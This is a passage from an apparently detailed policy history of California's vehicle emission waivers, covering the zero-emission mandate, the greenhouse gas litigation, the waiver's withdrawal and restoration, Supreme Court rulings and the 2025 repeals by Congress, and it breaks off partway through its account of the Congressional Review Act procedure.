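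In 1996, in return for CARB's first retreat from the mandate, the seven carmakers then subject to it agreed to put more than 1,800 battery cars on California's roads. They also promised to make up for the lost pollution cuts by selling low-emission cars nationwide years before federal law could require them, and they kept that promise through the national program. Although the mandate failed in California, it helped to spread the state's other standards because carmakers badly wanted to be rid of it.

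States that depend on California's exception have to give up a standard when California does, as New York and Massachusetts found. New York tried to keep the original mandate for 1998 to 2002, but in 1998 the Second Circuit held that federal law preempted it because California no longer had a matching rule. Massachusetts turned the terms of California's agreements with carmakers into regulations. The First Circuit struck those down in 2000 because the agreements were voluntary contracts, not standards that another state could adopt. The two states accused CARB and the carmakers of choosing contracts deliberately to shut them out.

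The National Research Council judged in 2006 that the electric cars CARB had envisioned "appear to have failed". General Motors alone had spent an estimated $1 billion on them. The council saw this as an argument for letting one state experiment, since the losses fell on a small part of the national market and CARB could revise its rules quickly. But CARB's own staff complained in 2000 that constant changes made it hard for anyone to plan.

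Battery cars have since reached the mass market, so the council's verdict looks premature, but CARB's forecasts were also wrong. After first being too optimistic about battery cars, the agency concluded in 2003 that they had no viable path to general sale and said it fully expected fuel-cell cars to succeed commercially. The mandate may have helped indirectly. The 2000 panel believed that research prompted by the mandate had improved the batteries in hybrids, although CARB had at first refused to give hybrids any credit toward the quota.

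### How strong is the evidence for a California effect?

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. In his account, companies that want to sell in a large, rich market adapt to its strict standards. They then have less reason to oppose similar standards at home, and may even favor them because they put less prepared rivals at a disadvantage. German carmakers, for example, supported tighter European emissions limits after learning to meet American ones.

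The legal scholar Ann Carlson offers a different explanation in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2009), crediting the federal scheme as well as California. In her account, Congress gave the state special power to regulate, and the state and federal governments then repeatedly built on each other's rules.

The emission limits, which the National Research Council lists by model year, fit Carlson's account better than a simple story of California leading. California's hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile took effect in 1977 and became the federal limit in 1980, but Congress had chosen that figure in 1970. California's nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile took effect in 1982 and became the federal limit 12 years later. The federal carbon monoxide limit was stricter than California's from 1980 to 1993. California usually led on cars, and EPA on diesel trucks and off-road diesel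 engines.

The council's review is the broadest assessment of this period. Its committee compared the technical work behind California's 1998 standards with EPA's work on Tier 2, studied how other states had adopted California's rules, and heard from regulators and manufacturers. It concluded that California's program had been "beneficial overall for air quality" and should continue, but called the program's costs and benefits "difficult to quantify". New cars in 2004 emitted 95 to 99 percent less per mile than 1967 models. Federal rules, cleaner fuel and better engines contributed to that drop along with California's standards, and the committee did not estimate what cars would have emitted without the state's standards.

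California's effect on federal standards is hard to measure. California is a single case, and every large carmaker in the country had to meet its rules at the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Case histories can show who acted first and sometimes, as with the carmakers' 1993 offer, what people wanted in return, but not how many years later a federal standard would have arrived without California. They also tend to overstate the effect of state rules, because few histories cover rules that nobody copied.

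Gloria Bergquist, a spokeswoman for the carmakers, responded to the review in the Los Angeles Times article *Challenge to State's Clean-Air Rules Rebuffed*. She said the industry had never suggested ending California's special status, but that EPA's program now gave states "comparable clean air benefits". That was roughly true for the older pollutants by 2006, partly because EPA had borrowed so much from California's standards.

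### Who follows California now

California and the places that follow its standards still make up about 40 percent of the new car market. CARB estimated their share at 39.7 percent using 2023 data, according to the Congressional Research Service. *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (CARB, 2022) put it at 39.6 percent in late 2021. At that time, states that had also adopted the zero-emission rules accounted for only 33.7 percent of sales.

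In CARB's 2021 edition of the same list, California accounted for 11.0 percent of national sales and New York, the largest adopter in the Northeast, for 6.1 percent. More than two-thirds of the buyers whose cars must meet California's standards therefore live in other states and cannot vote in California. Yet the National Research Council found that CARB routinely considers only the costs and effects within California when it writes a standard.

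## The dispute over greenhouse gas standards, 2002 to 2012

In July 2002 California became the first state to require cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. Ten years later its limits had become the basis of a national standard, after lawsuits in three states, a Supreme Court ruling, EPA's only outright denial of a waiver, and a new president's instruction to reconsider that denial. This is one of the clearest cases of a state law leading to a federal one. The national standard also gave carmakers the single set of rules they had wanted since the 1960s.

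### California's limits

The 2002 law, Assembly Bill 1493 (AB 1493), ordered CARB to achieve the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction" in greenhouse gas emissions, starting with 2009 models. The rules had to be economical for the owner over the life of the vehicle, so CARB could count fuel savings against a higher purchase price.

CARB adopted its rules in September 2004. The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*, a 2007 ruling on a challenge by the carmakers, gives the limits in grams of carbon dioxide per mile, along with the carmakers' conversion of them into miles per gallon:

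| | 2009 limit | 2016 limit | Equivalent mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and the lightest trucks | 323 | 205 | 27.6 rising to 43.7 |
| Heavier light trucks and large passenger vehicles | 439 | 332 | 20.3 rising to 26.9 |

Each limit applied to the average emissions of the vehicles a company sold, as in the 1990 low-emission program. Companies could save or trade credits and had five years to make up a shortfall. They could also earn credits for air conditioners that leaked less refrigerant, a potent greenhouse gas. That option mattered later in court because it meant that reducing fuel use was not the only way to comply.

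CARB asked EPA for a waiver in December 2005. By 2007 eleven other states had adopted the rules and were waiting for EPA's answer.

### Where the carmakers sued

The carmakers relied mainly on EPCA, the fuel economy law that bars state rules "related to" federal mileage standards. In 2002, they had used it to win an injunction from the federal court in Fresno against the zero-emission mandate. CARB then settled, so no judge finally decided whether EPCA preempted the mandate.

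In December 2004 the carmakers returned to the same court to challenge the greenhouse gas rules, with a local dealer, Central Valley Chrysler-Jeep, as the lead plaintiff. They sued in Vermont in November 2005, again alongside local dealers, and in Rhode Island in February 2006.

After the 2002 injunction, Fresno was an obvious place for the carmakers to sue, but Vermont was not. In *What Was the Auto Industry Thinking?*, Lazarus (2007) wondered why anyone would bring a test case in a state so closely associated with environmentalism, before a judge, William Sessions, who was a trustee of Vermont Law School. Suing in several states gave the industry more chances both to win and to lose, and the Vermont case came to trial first. The state twice asked Sessions to wait for the Fresno case and a pending Supreme Court decision. It also argued that the suit was premature because EPA had not yet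 ruled on the waiver. The carmakers insisted on going ahead, and Sessions agreed. Lazarus thought the decision to proceed was the weakest part of the ruling, and that the carmakers might have been better off losing the point.

The carmakers also claimed that the rules burdened interstate commerce, broke antitrust law and intruded on the president's foreign policy. The commerce and antitrust claims never reached trial, because Judge Anthony Ishii dismissed them in Fresno and the carmakers dropped them in Vermont. On foreign policy, the carmakers argued that it was United States policy to avoid binding limits at home while negotiating with other countries. Sessions wrote that he had "searched in vain for this policy", and noted that the State Department had praised California's program in a report to other governments.

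But Ishii at first sided with the industry on EPCA, the federal fuel economy law. In September 2006 he rejected California's argument that a waiver would protect its rules from that law, as he recounts in *Central Valley Chrysler-Jeep, Inc. v. Goldstone* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2007). In January 2007 he barred the state from enforcing the rules without a waiver or a new federal law, and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled.

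### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

The Supreme Court case began when EPA refused a request from several states and environmental groups to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA said it had no authority to do so. It added that limiting carbon dioxide would mean tightening mileage standards, which was the Transportation Department's job.

In April 2007 the Court ruled 5 to 4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA therefore had to decide whether these gases endanger health or welfare, or give a reasonable explanation for not deciding. The majority also rejected the argument about mileage. It wrote that the two agencies' duties "may overlap", but that each agency could carry out its own duties and avoid inconsistency.

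The ruling did not mention California's waiver, but it meant EPA could no longer treat carbon dioxide as outside the Clean Air Act. It also badly weakened the carmakers' claim that fuel economy law ruled out limits on that gas. By then EPA had held California's request for 16 months. Before the end of April, it announced public hearings.

### Two routes to the same answer

Sessions ruled in September 2007. He first considered whether a California standard with a waiver is the kind of state law that EPCA can displace. EPCA requires the fuel economy agency to consider "other motor vehicle standards of the Government" when it sets mileage standards. The original 1975 text counted California standards approved by EPA as federal ones. Congress dropped that passage when it reorganized the statute in 1994, but said it was making no substantive change. The fuel economy agency had treated California's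 standards as federal for decades, as the Environmental Protection Network's *Potential Preemption Under EPCA* (2020) also points out. Sessions concluded that the case involved two federal laws, which a court must reconcile if it can, and that preemption did not apply.

Sessions went on to test the rules as ordinary state law because EPCA's wording "appears literally to forbid" them. A broad reading of "related to" could cover nearly anything that affects mileage, including decades of smog rules. Sessions thought Congress could not have told the agency to take California's standards into account while also abolishing them. He also did not accept that the limits were in effect mileage standards. For example, a fleet with more cars running on a mostly ethanol fuel would get fewer miles per gallon but emit less greenhouse gas once the fuel's production was counted.

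The carmakers' engineer, Harold Haskew, testified in response that even a company that eliminated its methane emissions and collected every air-conditioning credit would still have to improve fuel economy to comply. Sessions replied that this did not turn an emission standard into a fuel economy standard. On the everyday meaning of "related to", the carmakers had the better argument. The states had a stronger argument that a waiver gives California's standards federal standing, but that argument does not help a state without a waiver.

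Ishii ruled for California that December without holding a trial. He agreed with Sessions about the result but used different reasoning, objecting that Sessions had never given a legal basis for treating a state rule as federal.

1. *Massachusetts v. EPA* showed that EPA may limit carbon dioxide even if carmakers must improve mileage to comply.
2. EPCA tells the fuel economy agency to consider emission standards, but no law tells EPA to consider mileage standards. If the two clash, the fuel economy agency has to adjust.
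3. Ishii found no legal basis for treating a California standard with a waiver differently from one that EPA wrote itself.

The third step is the easiest to challenge. The Clean Air Act treats compliance with California's standards as compliance with federal ones only "for purposes of this subchapter", and Ishii had relied on that phrase in 2006 to reach the opposite conclusion. He now thought the Supreme Court's ruling required him to reconsider what Congress had intended.

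The carmakers dropped their cases before any appeals court reviewed either decision. In March 2026 the federal government raised the argument again in a suit in Ishii's district. The complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. California Air Resources Board* (2026), asserts that a waiver "has no effect on EPCA preemption" and calls carbon dioxide limits and mileage standards two sides of the same coin.

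### The evidence on cost

The Vermont trial lasted 16 days, and most of the evidence concerned whether carmakers could meet the limits at a bearable cost. If they could not, the rules would conflict with EPCA, which requires mileage standards to be technologically feasible and economically practicable. The forecasts were very far apart:

| Source | Added cost per vehicle | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
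| Thomas Austin, the carmakers' main expert | About $2,500 for Honda, Toyota and Hyundai; over $4,500 for General Motors, Nissan and Volkswagen | General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler would stop selling cars in the states with the rules |
| General Motors | Over $6,000 | Even with hybrids making up more than 80 percent of its fleet, it would miss the 2016 limits |
| Ford | $500 to $2,000 on average | It could comply through 2011 but not from 2012 |
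| K.G. Duleep, the states' expert | About $1,500 | The industry could comply with technology in use or close to production |

DaimlerChrysler said that if it complied by withdrawing models, the only cars it still sold in Vermont by 2016 would be a two-seat Smart and a small car called a Chery.

Sessions did not believe the industry's forecasts. Austin had left out diesel engines, plug-in hybrids, small turbocharged engines, tires with less rolling resistance and other options. General Motors had assumed no improvement in mileage from 2011 to 2016 when it forecast how far its normal business plan would fall short of the standards. The evidence before Sessions also included the industry's past predictions. In 1973 General Motors had warned that putting catalytic converters on all its 1975 models could conceivably bring "complete stoppage of the entire production", but it then installed them.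 In 1994 Austin's firm, Sierra Research, had estimated the cost of California's low-emission standards for the carmakers, and its estimate was several times the cost CARB later reported.

The forecasts of job losses depended on the same cost estimates. Ronald Harbour, an expert for the carmakers, predicted that the rules would eliminate 65,000 American jobs if Austin's estimates were right, but about 14,000 if CARB's were. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler already planned to cut a combined total of about 75,000 jobs for other reasons.

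The carmakers had the burden of proof, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont held only that they had not met it, which did not prove that Duleep was right. Duleep had analyzed the industry as a whole, so he did not have to guess each company's future, but his analysis did not show how much harder the limits would be for General Motors than for Honda. The estimate that drivers would save about $5,000 on fuel over a car's life assumed gasoline at $3 a gallon.

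Better evidence is that the carmakers themselves, two years after the trial, accepted national standards meant to cut greenhouse gases at least as much as California's rules. Their acceptance does not prove they had misled the court, since Austin had testified that the average cost per vehicle would be lower if the same limits applied nationwide. That point supports the case for one national standard, but not the claim that companies could not build cars that met the limits.

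### The denial

Both sides in Vermont had tried the case on the assumption that EPA would grant the waiver, as it nearly always had. On December 19, 2007, a week after Ishii's ruling, EPA administrator Stephen Johnson wrote to Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger that he would deny it.

EPA's *California Greenhouse-Gas Waiver Request*, a web page from 2008, says the letter set out Johnson's intent to deny the waiver "in favor of a national solution", which is not one of the legal grounds for denial. Ten weeks later, Johnson signed the formal decision, which relied instead on the claim that California did not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA reasoned that greenhouse gas concentrations are "basically uniform across the globe" and have no special connection to California's "peculiar local conditions".

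The Congressional Research Service's *California's Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases* cites press reports that Johnson acted against the unanimous advice of EPA's technical and legal staff. That advice suggests that the denial did not originate in the agency's own reading of the law, though it does not settle what the statute means.

California first argued that EPA should read that test more broadly, so that the state's smog was enough to meet it. It also argued that even if EPA looked only at the greenhouse gas limits, the state had unusual reasons to fear warming. Hotter days produce more ozone in cities that already have too much, and the state depends heavily on mountain snow for water.

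The second reply is weaker than the first. Many states can point to serious harm from a warmer climate, and California's limits alone could do little to slow the warming. But Johnson's reading also has a problem, because if conditions must be local in cause, a state can hardly ever limit a pollutant that spreads around the world, however capable its regulators are. By the same logic, it could hardly ever limit an AI system whose harms cross state lines. Under the reading California preferred, by contrast, an opponent has almost no chance of defeating any California vehicle standard on this ground as long as Los Angeles has smog, even if the standard has little to do with smog.

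The "national solution" was also weaker than California's rules. Congress had just raised the federal mileage standard to 35 miles per gallon by 2020. In February 2008 CARB calculated that its own rules would bring California's vehicles to about 43 miles per gallon by then. The comparison helped California show that it would cut emissions faster, but opponents could also use it to argue that EPCA preempted the state's rules. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes it in its 2026 complaint as proof that CARB knew its rules were about fuel economy.

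California and environmental groups challenged the denial in the D.C. Circuit, and 18 states joined them. The court never decided whether Johnson's reading was correct, because the next administration withdrew the denial.

### The reversal

On January 21, 2009, the day after Barack Obama became president, CARB asked EPA to reconsider its denial of the waiver, according to an EPA chronology (2011). Five days later Obama ordered EPA to assess whether the denial had been appropriate. EPA reopened the matter in February, held another hearing and granted the waiver on June 30.

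EPA now called the broader reading of the test the "better approach" and concluded that it could not deny the request for lack of need. EPA had also read the test this way before 2008, so the denial was the exception. But the agency's new leaders reversed the decision even though neither the statute nor California's rules had changed.

### The 2009 agreement

The California Air Resources Board dates the agreement to May 19, 2009, six weeks before the waiver. EPA and the Transportation Department would write matching national standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy, covering 2012 to 2016 models. These had to achieve "equivalent or greater greenhouse gas benefits" than California's rules. The carmakers would eventually drop their lawsuits and would not bring similar ones or challenge the waiver. California would keep its own limits but treat any car that met the federal greenhouse gas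 standards for those years as meeting them.

For five model years, California gave up the chance to set stricter limits than the rest of the country in return for similar limits in every state. The carmakers dropped their legal claims and accepted faster improvements nationwide than Congress had required, but they could now build one fleet to satisfy EPA, the fuel economy agency and California. The federal government gave up the option of leaving vehicle emissions to a slower mileage program, although after *Massachusetts v. EPA* it could not have put off a decision forever.

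The two agencies issued the first joint standards in May 2010. If carmakers met them through better mileage alone, the average new vehicle would reach 35.5 miles per gallon in 2016. A second set, issued in October 2012 for 2017 to 2025 models, raised that figure to 54.5 on the same assumption.

The Congressional Research Service lists a waiver for California's 2017 to 2025 standards among the terms of the 2009 agreement. This seems to combine two separate agreements, since CARB's account of the 2009 agreement covers standards only through 2016, and the letter the Service cites for California's commitment dates from July 2011. EPA granted the waiver for the 2017 to 2025 standards in January 2013.

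The second bargain was less secure than the first. CARB said it would accept cars that met the federal standards only if the final federal rule kept the greenhouse gas cuts that EPA had proposed in December 2011. EPA and the fuel economy agency promised to review the 2022 to 2025 standards before they took effect. The review gave a later administration a chance to weaken the federal standards, and CARB's condition gave California a reason to return to its own if that happened. Both happened after 2017, and EPA withdrew the waiver in 2019.

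### Why the carmakers settled

By May 2009 the carmakers had lost in two trial courts, and EPA was reconsidering its denial of California's waiver on the president's orders. Fourteen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted California's limits. If EPA granted the waiver, companies would have to average their sales under California's rules in those places while meeting separate federal mileage standards in all 50 states. That would be harder to plan for than one national standard, even a strict one.

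The automakers did not drop their lawsuits immediately. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie* lists a voluntary motion to dismiss filed in April 2010, when the first national standards were nearly in force. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010) was still challenging the waiver in the D.C. Circuit that June, and the court dismissed the case in 2011 without deciding whether EPA had been right to grant the waiver.

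The state law shaped the result most, because the agreement used California's limits as the benchmark for the national ones. Federal limits on greenhouse gases might well have come anyway after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but there is little reason to think they would have come as early or been as strict. Only 17 months before the agreement, Congress had chosen a much slower schedule for raising fuel economy.

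The court rulings mattered mainly because they removed other ways to block California's rules. The Supreme Court rejected EPA's claim that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the trial courts rejected the challenges that were the carmakers' best hope of stopping the rules if EPA granted a waiver. But none of these rulings allowed California to enforce its rules, and the two trial court victories had no practical effect while Johnson's denial of the waiver stood.

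The change of president was probably decisive for the timing, because EPA refused California's request and then granted the same request under the same statute within 16 months. California had a strong legal case and many allied states, but it could not act until a federal administration wanted it to.

The effect of the carmakers' financial rescue on the agreement is harder to judge. General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal loans. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks before the agreement, and General Motors did so less than two weeks after it. The two companies were unlikely to keep suing over a policy the White House supported. But Ford, Toyota and Honda accepted the same terms without a rescue. The rescue may have sped up the deal, but the carmakers had other reasons to want it. They had sought a similar bargain with the northeastern states in the 1990s, when their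 finances were much stronger.

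## The waiver withdrawn and restored, 2018 to 2025

EPA Administrator Gina McCarthy finished the promised review of the 2022 to 2025 federal standards in January 2017, in the final days of the Obama administration, and left them unchanged. In April 2018 EPA, now under President Donald Trump, reversed that decision and called the standards too strict. That August it proposed weaker ones jointly with the fuel economy agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). EPA also proposed to withdraw the part of California's 2013 waiver that covered the state's greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission quotas for 2021 to 2025 models.

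California had promised to accept cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards. In December 2018 it limited that promise to the standards EPA had written in 2012, so if EPA weakened its standards, carmakers would again have to meet two sets.

On September 18, 2019, Trump announced on Twitter that he was revoking the waiver "to produce far less expensive cars for the consumer" and to make cars safer, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Rescinds California's Authority to Regulate Vehicle Tailpipe Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Neither reason is a legal ground for refusing a waiver, and the formal decision, issued the next day, relied on other grounds.

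### The two grounds

The first ground for withdrawing the waiver was EPCA, the fuel economy law. In EPA and NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule Part One* (2019), NHTSA argued that state limits on carbon dioxide undermined its program. Congress had told it to weigh fuel savings against cost and feasibility, and a state that forced carmakers to add more technology would impose costs that NHTSA had not counted. NHTSA applied the same reasoning to zero-emission quotas, because selling more electric cars raises a company's average mileage. It exempted only rules that did not affect mileage, such as limits on refrigerant leaks. EPA then concluded that EPCA had made California's standards void from the start, so the waiver for them was invalid too.

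NHTSA said it had held this position for nearly two decades. It had argued for preemption as early as 2002, but in 2010 it deferred the question and did not return to it until 2018. EPA's use of the argument was also open to challenge, because a conflict with EPCA is not one of the Clean Air Act's three grounds for refusing a waiver.

EPA's second ground was that California did not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". As in the 2008 denial, the agency judged the greenhouse gas standards on their own and held that they did not address a pollution problem specific to the state. It added that they would not "meaningfully" reduce the global problem.

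The withdrawal took effect in November 2019. Fourteen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted the greenhouse gas standards, and twelve of those states had also adopted the quotas. They could no longer enforce these rules. EPA also reinterpreted section 177, which lets other states copy California's standards, as covering only pollutants with local or regional effects. Under that reading, even a future waiver for greenhouse gases would have applied only to California.

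### Whether EPA could withdraw a waiver at all

The Clean Air Act has no procedure for withdrawing a waiver, so environmental groups told EPA that it had "arrogated to itself power only Congress can exercise". CARB argued that EPA had at most a limited power to withdraw one.

EPA replied that agencies can generally reconsider their decisions, and that nothing in the statute removed that power. It noted that CARB had relied on the same principle when it asked EPA to reconsider the 2008 denial. A waiver also depends partly on forecasts of technology and cost, and EPA thought it must be able to act if they proved wrong. The carmakers' trade association warned that waivers would otherwise be "a one-way ratchet". EPA's best historical evidence was a 1967 Senate report, which described a right to withdraw a waiver as "implicit" if California "no longer complies with the conditions of the waiver".

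These arguments support some power to withdraw a waiver, but they fit the 2019 decision poorly. EPA based that withdrawal on a new reading of the law, not on a failed forecast or a finding that California had broken the waiver's conditions. There was also little precedent for it. In the early 1980s, for example, EPA reopened a waiver for motorcycle fuel tank rules but left it in place.

EPA also decided that nobody had relied on the 2013 waiver heavily enough to prevent its withdrawal. By then the waiver was more than six years old, and carmakers and a dozen states had made plans around it. California and others challenged the withdrawal in the D.C. Circuit, but the next administration reversed it before the court ruled.

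### The carmakers split

In July 2019, two months before the withdrawal, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a voluntary framework with California. They would cut greenhouse gas emissions from their new vehicles nationwide by an average of 3.7 percent a year from model year 2022 through 2026. Credits for electric and other advanced vehicles could cover one percentage point of the annual cut. The companies also promised not to challenge California's authority to set greenhouse gas limits or zero-emission quotas. In return, California would accept cars that met these terms as complying with its own rules. Volvo joined later, and all five companies signed binding agreements in August 2020.

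When these companies announced the deal, it was looser than federal law, although people often describe them as accepting stricter rules than the law required. The 2012 federal standards were still in force and called for cuts of about 5 percent a year, so California was offering the companies some relief. EPA and NHTSA themselves complained that the state was letting the companies meet "reduced standards". The deal became stricter than federal law only in April 2020, when the two agencies finished their own standards, which required improvements of 1.5 percent a year.

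The companies still had reasons to prefer the deal to waiting. They had already invested in cleaner models and saw growing demand for electric cars, according to an EPA explanation that Judge Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeats. EPA gave that explanation in December 2021, while tightening the federal standards, so it had an interest in showing that the industry could meet them. But the deal also reduced a company's risk. A company that signed could build one fleet for the whole country and knew its target through 2026, whoever won the lawsuit over the waiver or the next election. A company that followed the weaker federal rule would have to catch up quickly in more than a dozen states if California won.

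General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler made the opposite choice. In October 2019 they joined the lawsuit on the federal government's side, arguing that it alone should set mileage standards. A single federal rule would have spared them the cost of meeting two, so they did not necessarily want the weakest possible standards. General Motors dropped out in November 2020, within three weeks of Joe Biden's election, and the other two followed in February 2021. The legal question had not changed, so they probably left because they no longer expected the federal government to defend the waiver's withdrawal.

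In August 2019 the Justice Department's antitrust division also began to investigate whether the first four companies to sign with California had broken competition law by agreeing with one another to cut emissions. Fifty years earlier the department had accused carmakers of colluding to delay pollution controls. It closed the new inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. That June, John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, told the House Judiciary Committee that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the companies on Twitter. The department denied any political motive. Whatever the motive, other companies considering signing had to weigh the risk of a federal investigation.

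### The waiver restored

The Biden administration undid the 2019 rule in two steps. The first came in December 2021, when NHTSA repealed its part in full with *Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Preemption*. NHTSA had decided that Congress never gave it the power to issue regulations on how far EPCA preempts state law. It also said the 2019 rule had been issued without considering how much states had come to rely on their programs.

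EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency held that it had only limited power to rescind waivers and had exceeded that power in 2019. It called EPCA irrelevant to a waiver decision and went back to judging whether California needed its vehicle program as a whole. It also dropped its narrow reading of section 177, saying that the section gives EPA no role.

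Besides relying on that broad reading, EPA argued that California needed these particular standards, because cars that burn less gasoline, or none, also emit less of the pollution that causes smog, and because the state faced rising risks from fires, heat and water shortages. EPA also addressed the objection that California's rules could not stop climate change, answering that the law did not require them to "independently solve" the problem. This argument for the standards is better than the one California had in 2008, because it ties the greenhouse gas standards to smog, which even the narrow reading covers. But it doesn't show that the conditions Congress had in mind include a warming climate, and no court has decided that question.

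By March 2022, California had been without the waiver for more than two years. The 2021 models had been sold and the 2022 models were in showrooms, so two of the five model years at stake were largely over.

### Equal sovereignty

Seventeen states led by Ohio sued over the restoration. So did businesses that sold fuel or the crops used to make it, including oil refiners, fuel retailers, soybean growers and corn ethanol companies, according to Climate Case Chart's *Ohio v. EPA*. Carmakers, who had to obey California's standards, had led the fight against them in Vermont in 2007, but none joined this challenge, and Ford asked to enter the case on EPA's side.

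All of them lost in the D.C. Circuit's *State of Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The court decided only one major argument on its merits, the states' constitutional claim that Congress had violated the principle of equal sovereignty by giving California a regulatory power that it denied to every other state.

The Supreme Court had invoked that principle only twice, both times in voting rights cases. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it freed states with a history of racial discrimination from having to get federal approval for changes to their voting rules. It held that Congress may treat states differently only if the difference is sufficiently related to the problem Congress is addressing. Ohio and its allies wanted a stricter version for the waiver that would bar Congress from ever giving one state more regulatory power than another.

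The D.C. Circuit refused for several reasons. No court had applied the principle to a law that Congress passed under its power over interstate commerce, which is very broad. *Shelby County* concerned elections, which states have traditionally run, while everyone in the Ohio case agreed that Congress may regulate pollution that crosses state lines. Even *Shelby County* did not forbid all unequal treatment of states. The court also noted that California has seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone pollution.

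The ruling makes sense on the precedents. Nobody in the case disputed that Congress could have barred all 50 states from setting emission standards, so it would be odd if Congress could not let one state keep some of that power, as Ohio argued. But the principle is new, and the Supreme Court has not said how far it extends. In December 2024 the Court turned down Ohio's appeal, as reported in FreightWaves' *Supreme Court won't review Ohio case, boosting California's emissions rules*. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so other states can raise the argument again.

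### *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*

The fuel companies had argued that EPA exceeded its powers under the Clean Air Act because California's rules were aimed at global climate change, not local air pollution. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that argument because it found that the companies lacked standing. A party suing in federal court has to show that the decision it challenges harmed it and that a ruling in its favor would probably repair at least some of the harm.

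Diamond Alternative Energy, a biofuel subsidiary of the refiner Valero, and the other fuel producers argued that California made carmakers sell more cars that use little or no liquid fuel, so drivers bought less fuel and the producers lost money. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could remedy that injury. Carmakers need years to change their product plans, and the judges saw no evidence that carmakers would sell more gasoline cars in the affected model years without the waiver. California made the same argument in the Supreme Court, citing "surging consumer demand" for electric cars, according to ELR's *Diamond Alternative Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025).

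That argument was awkward for the state. If its rules had little effect on what carmakers built, the fuel producers' standing was weaker, but so was California's claim that it needed the rules. The argument could still have been true, since the state wrote the rules in 2012 and the market for electric cars had grown greatly since then.

On June 20, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 for the fuel producers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that striking down the regulations would "likely redress at least some" of the producers' losses, which was enough to give them standing. Farah and Clark (2025) point out in *Supreme Court green-lights suit against California waiver authority* that the Court did not adopt the broader, "categorical" rule on standing that the producers had requested. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. Dewey (2025) describes Jackson's opinion as sharp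 in *Quick Take*. Jackson thought the case would feed a perception that moneyed interests get relief from the Court more easily than ordinary citizens do.

The justices did not decide whether the waiver was lawful. Kavanaugh wrote that EPA and California "may or may not prevail on the merits", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Kavanaugh's emissions opinion invites future challenges from fossil fuel producers* (2025). After the ruling, California can no longer protect a waiver just by reaching agreement with carmakers, because the oil and ethanol industries can sue on their own.

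The case then went back to the D.C. Circuit, which asked the parties in September 2025 to propose next steps, according to Inside EPA's *Court Eyes Next Steps In Fight Over EPA's 2022 California Emissions Waiver* (2025). The parties have repeatedly persuaded the court to keep the case on hold. In March 2026 EPA told the court that it might take action that would make a ruling unnecessary, and in June the agency sent the disputed waiver to Congress for possible repeal. Nearly seven years after the withdrawal, no court had decided whether EPA was entitled to withdraw the waiver or to restore it.

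### Who pays for the reversals

Between 2008 and 2022 EPA denied, granted, withdrew and restored permission for California to limit greenhouse gases from cars. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, although the Trump administration took more than two years to withdraw the permission. Lawsuits did not settle the matter, because each new administration dropped its predecessor's position before the judges could rule on it.

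Cars take years to design, so companies had to commit money before they knew which rules would apply. A company planning its 2023 models in 2018 had to allow for both the federal standards of 2012 and a proposal to weaken them. The federal government adopted looser limits for those cars in April 2020, then replaced them with tighter ones in December 2021, months before most of the cars went on sale. Over the same period, it also withdrew and restored the waiver for California's own standards for those cars.

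This history supports a single national rule less than it may seem to. EPA and NHTSA had promised that federal control would bring "one actual, durable national program", but their own standards lasted about 20 months. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would also reconsider the greenhouse gas standards it had inherited from the Biden administration. Carmakers would have faced most of these reversals even if California had never had a waiver. The waiver added the risk that standards in California and the states that follow it would appear or disappear at the same time. State AI safety laws don't depend on a federal agency's permission, so a new president cannot suspend them in this way.

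Companies that comply early can lose the most when a rule disappears, because they have paid for technology that their rivals no longer need. Manufacturers with more than 90 percent of California's truck market had agreed to meet the state's standards whether or not those standards were legally in force. In 2025, the law firm Holland & Knight warned that losing the waivers could give an advantage to makers of conventional trucks that had not signed the agreement. Agreements like this one and the 2019 framework, like AI companies' voluntary commitments, can outlast an election only if the companies keep to them. In August 2025, two months after the repeal of the truck waivers, four of the largest truck makers sued to get out of their agreement.

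## Congress repeals California waivers, 2025 to 2026

EPA withdrew a waiver in 2019, but the next administration reversed the withdrawal less than three years later. In February 2025 the second Trump administration took a route that is harder to undo and asked Congress to cancel three of California's newest waivers under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). Congress did so within four months.

### How the Congressional Review Act works

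Congress passed the Congressional Review Act (CRA) in 1996 so it could quickly cancel new federal regulations. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the procedure in the 2026 ruling on older waivers.

1. An agency adopts a rule. The CRA borrows its definition from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies act. A rule is an agency statement with "future effect" that carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy. The CRA leaves out rules "of particular applicability", which apply to a named party, and most rules about an agency's own staff and procedures.
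2. Before the rule takes effect, the agency sends a report with a copy of it to both houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.
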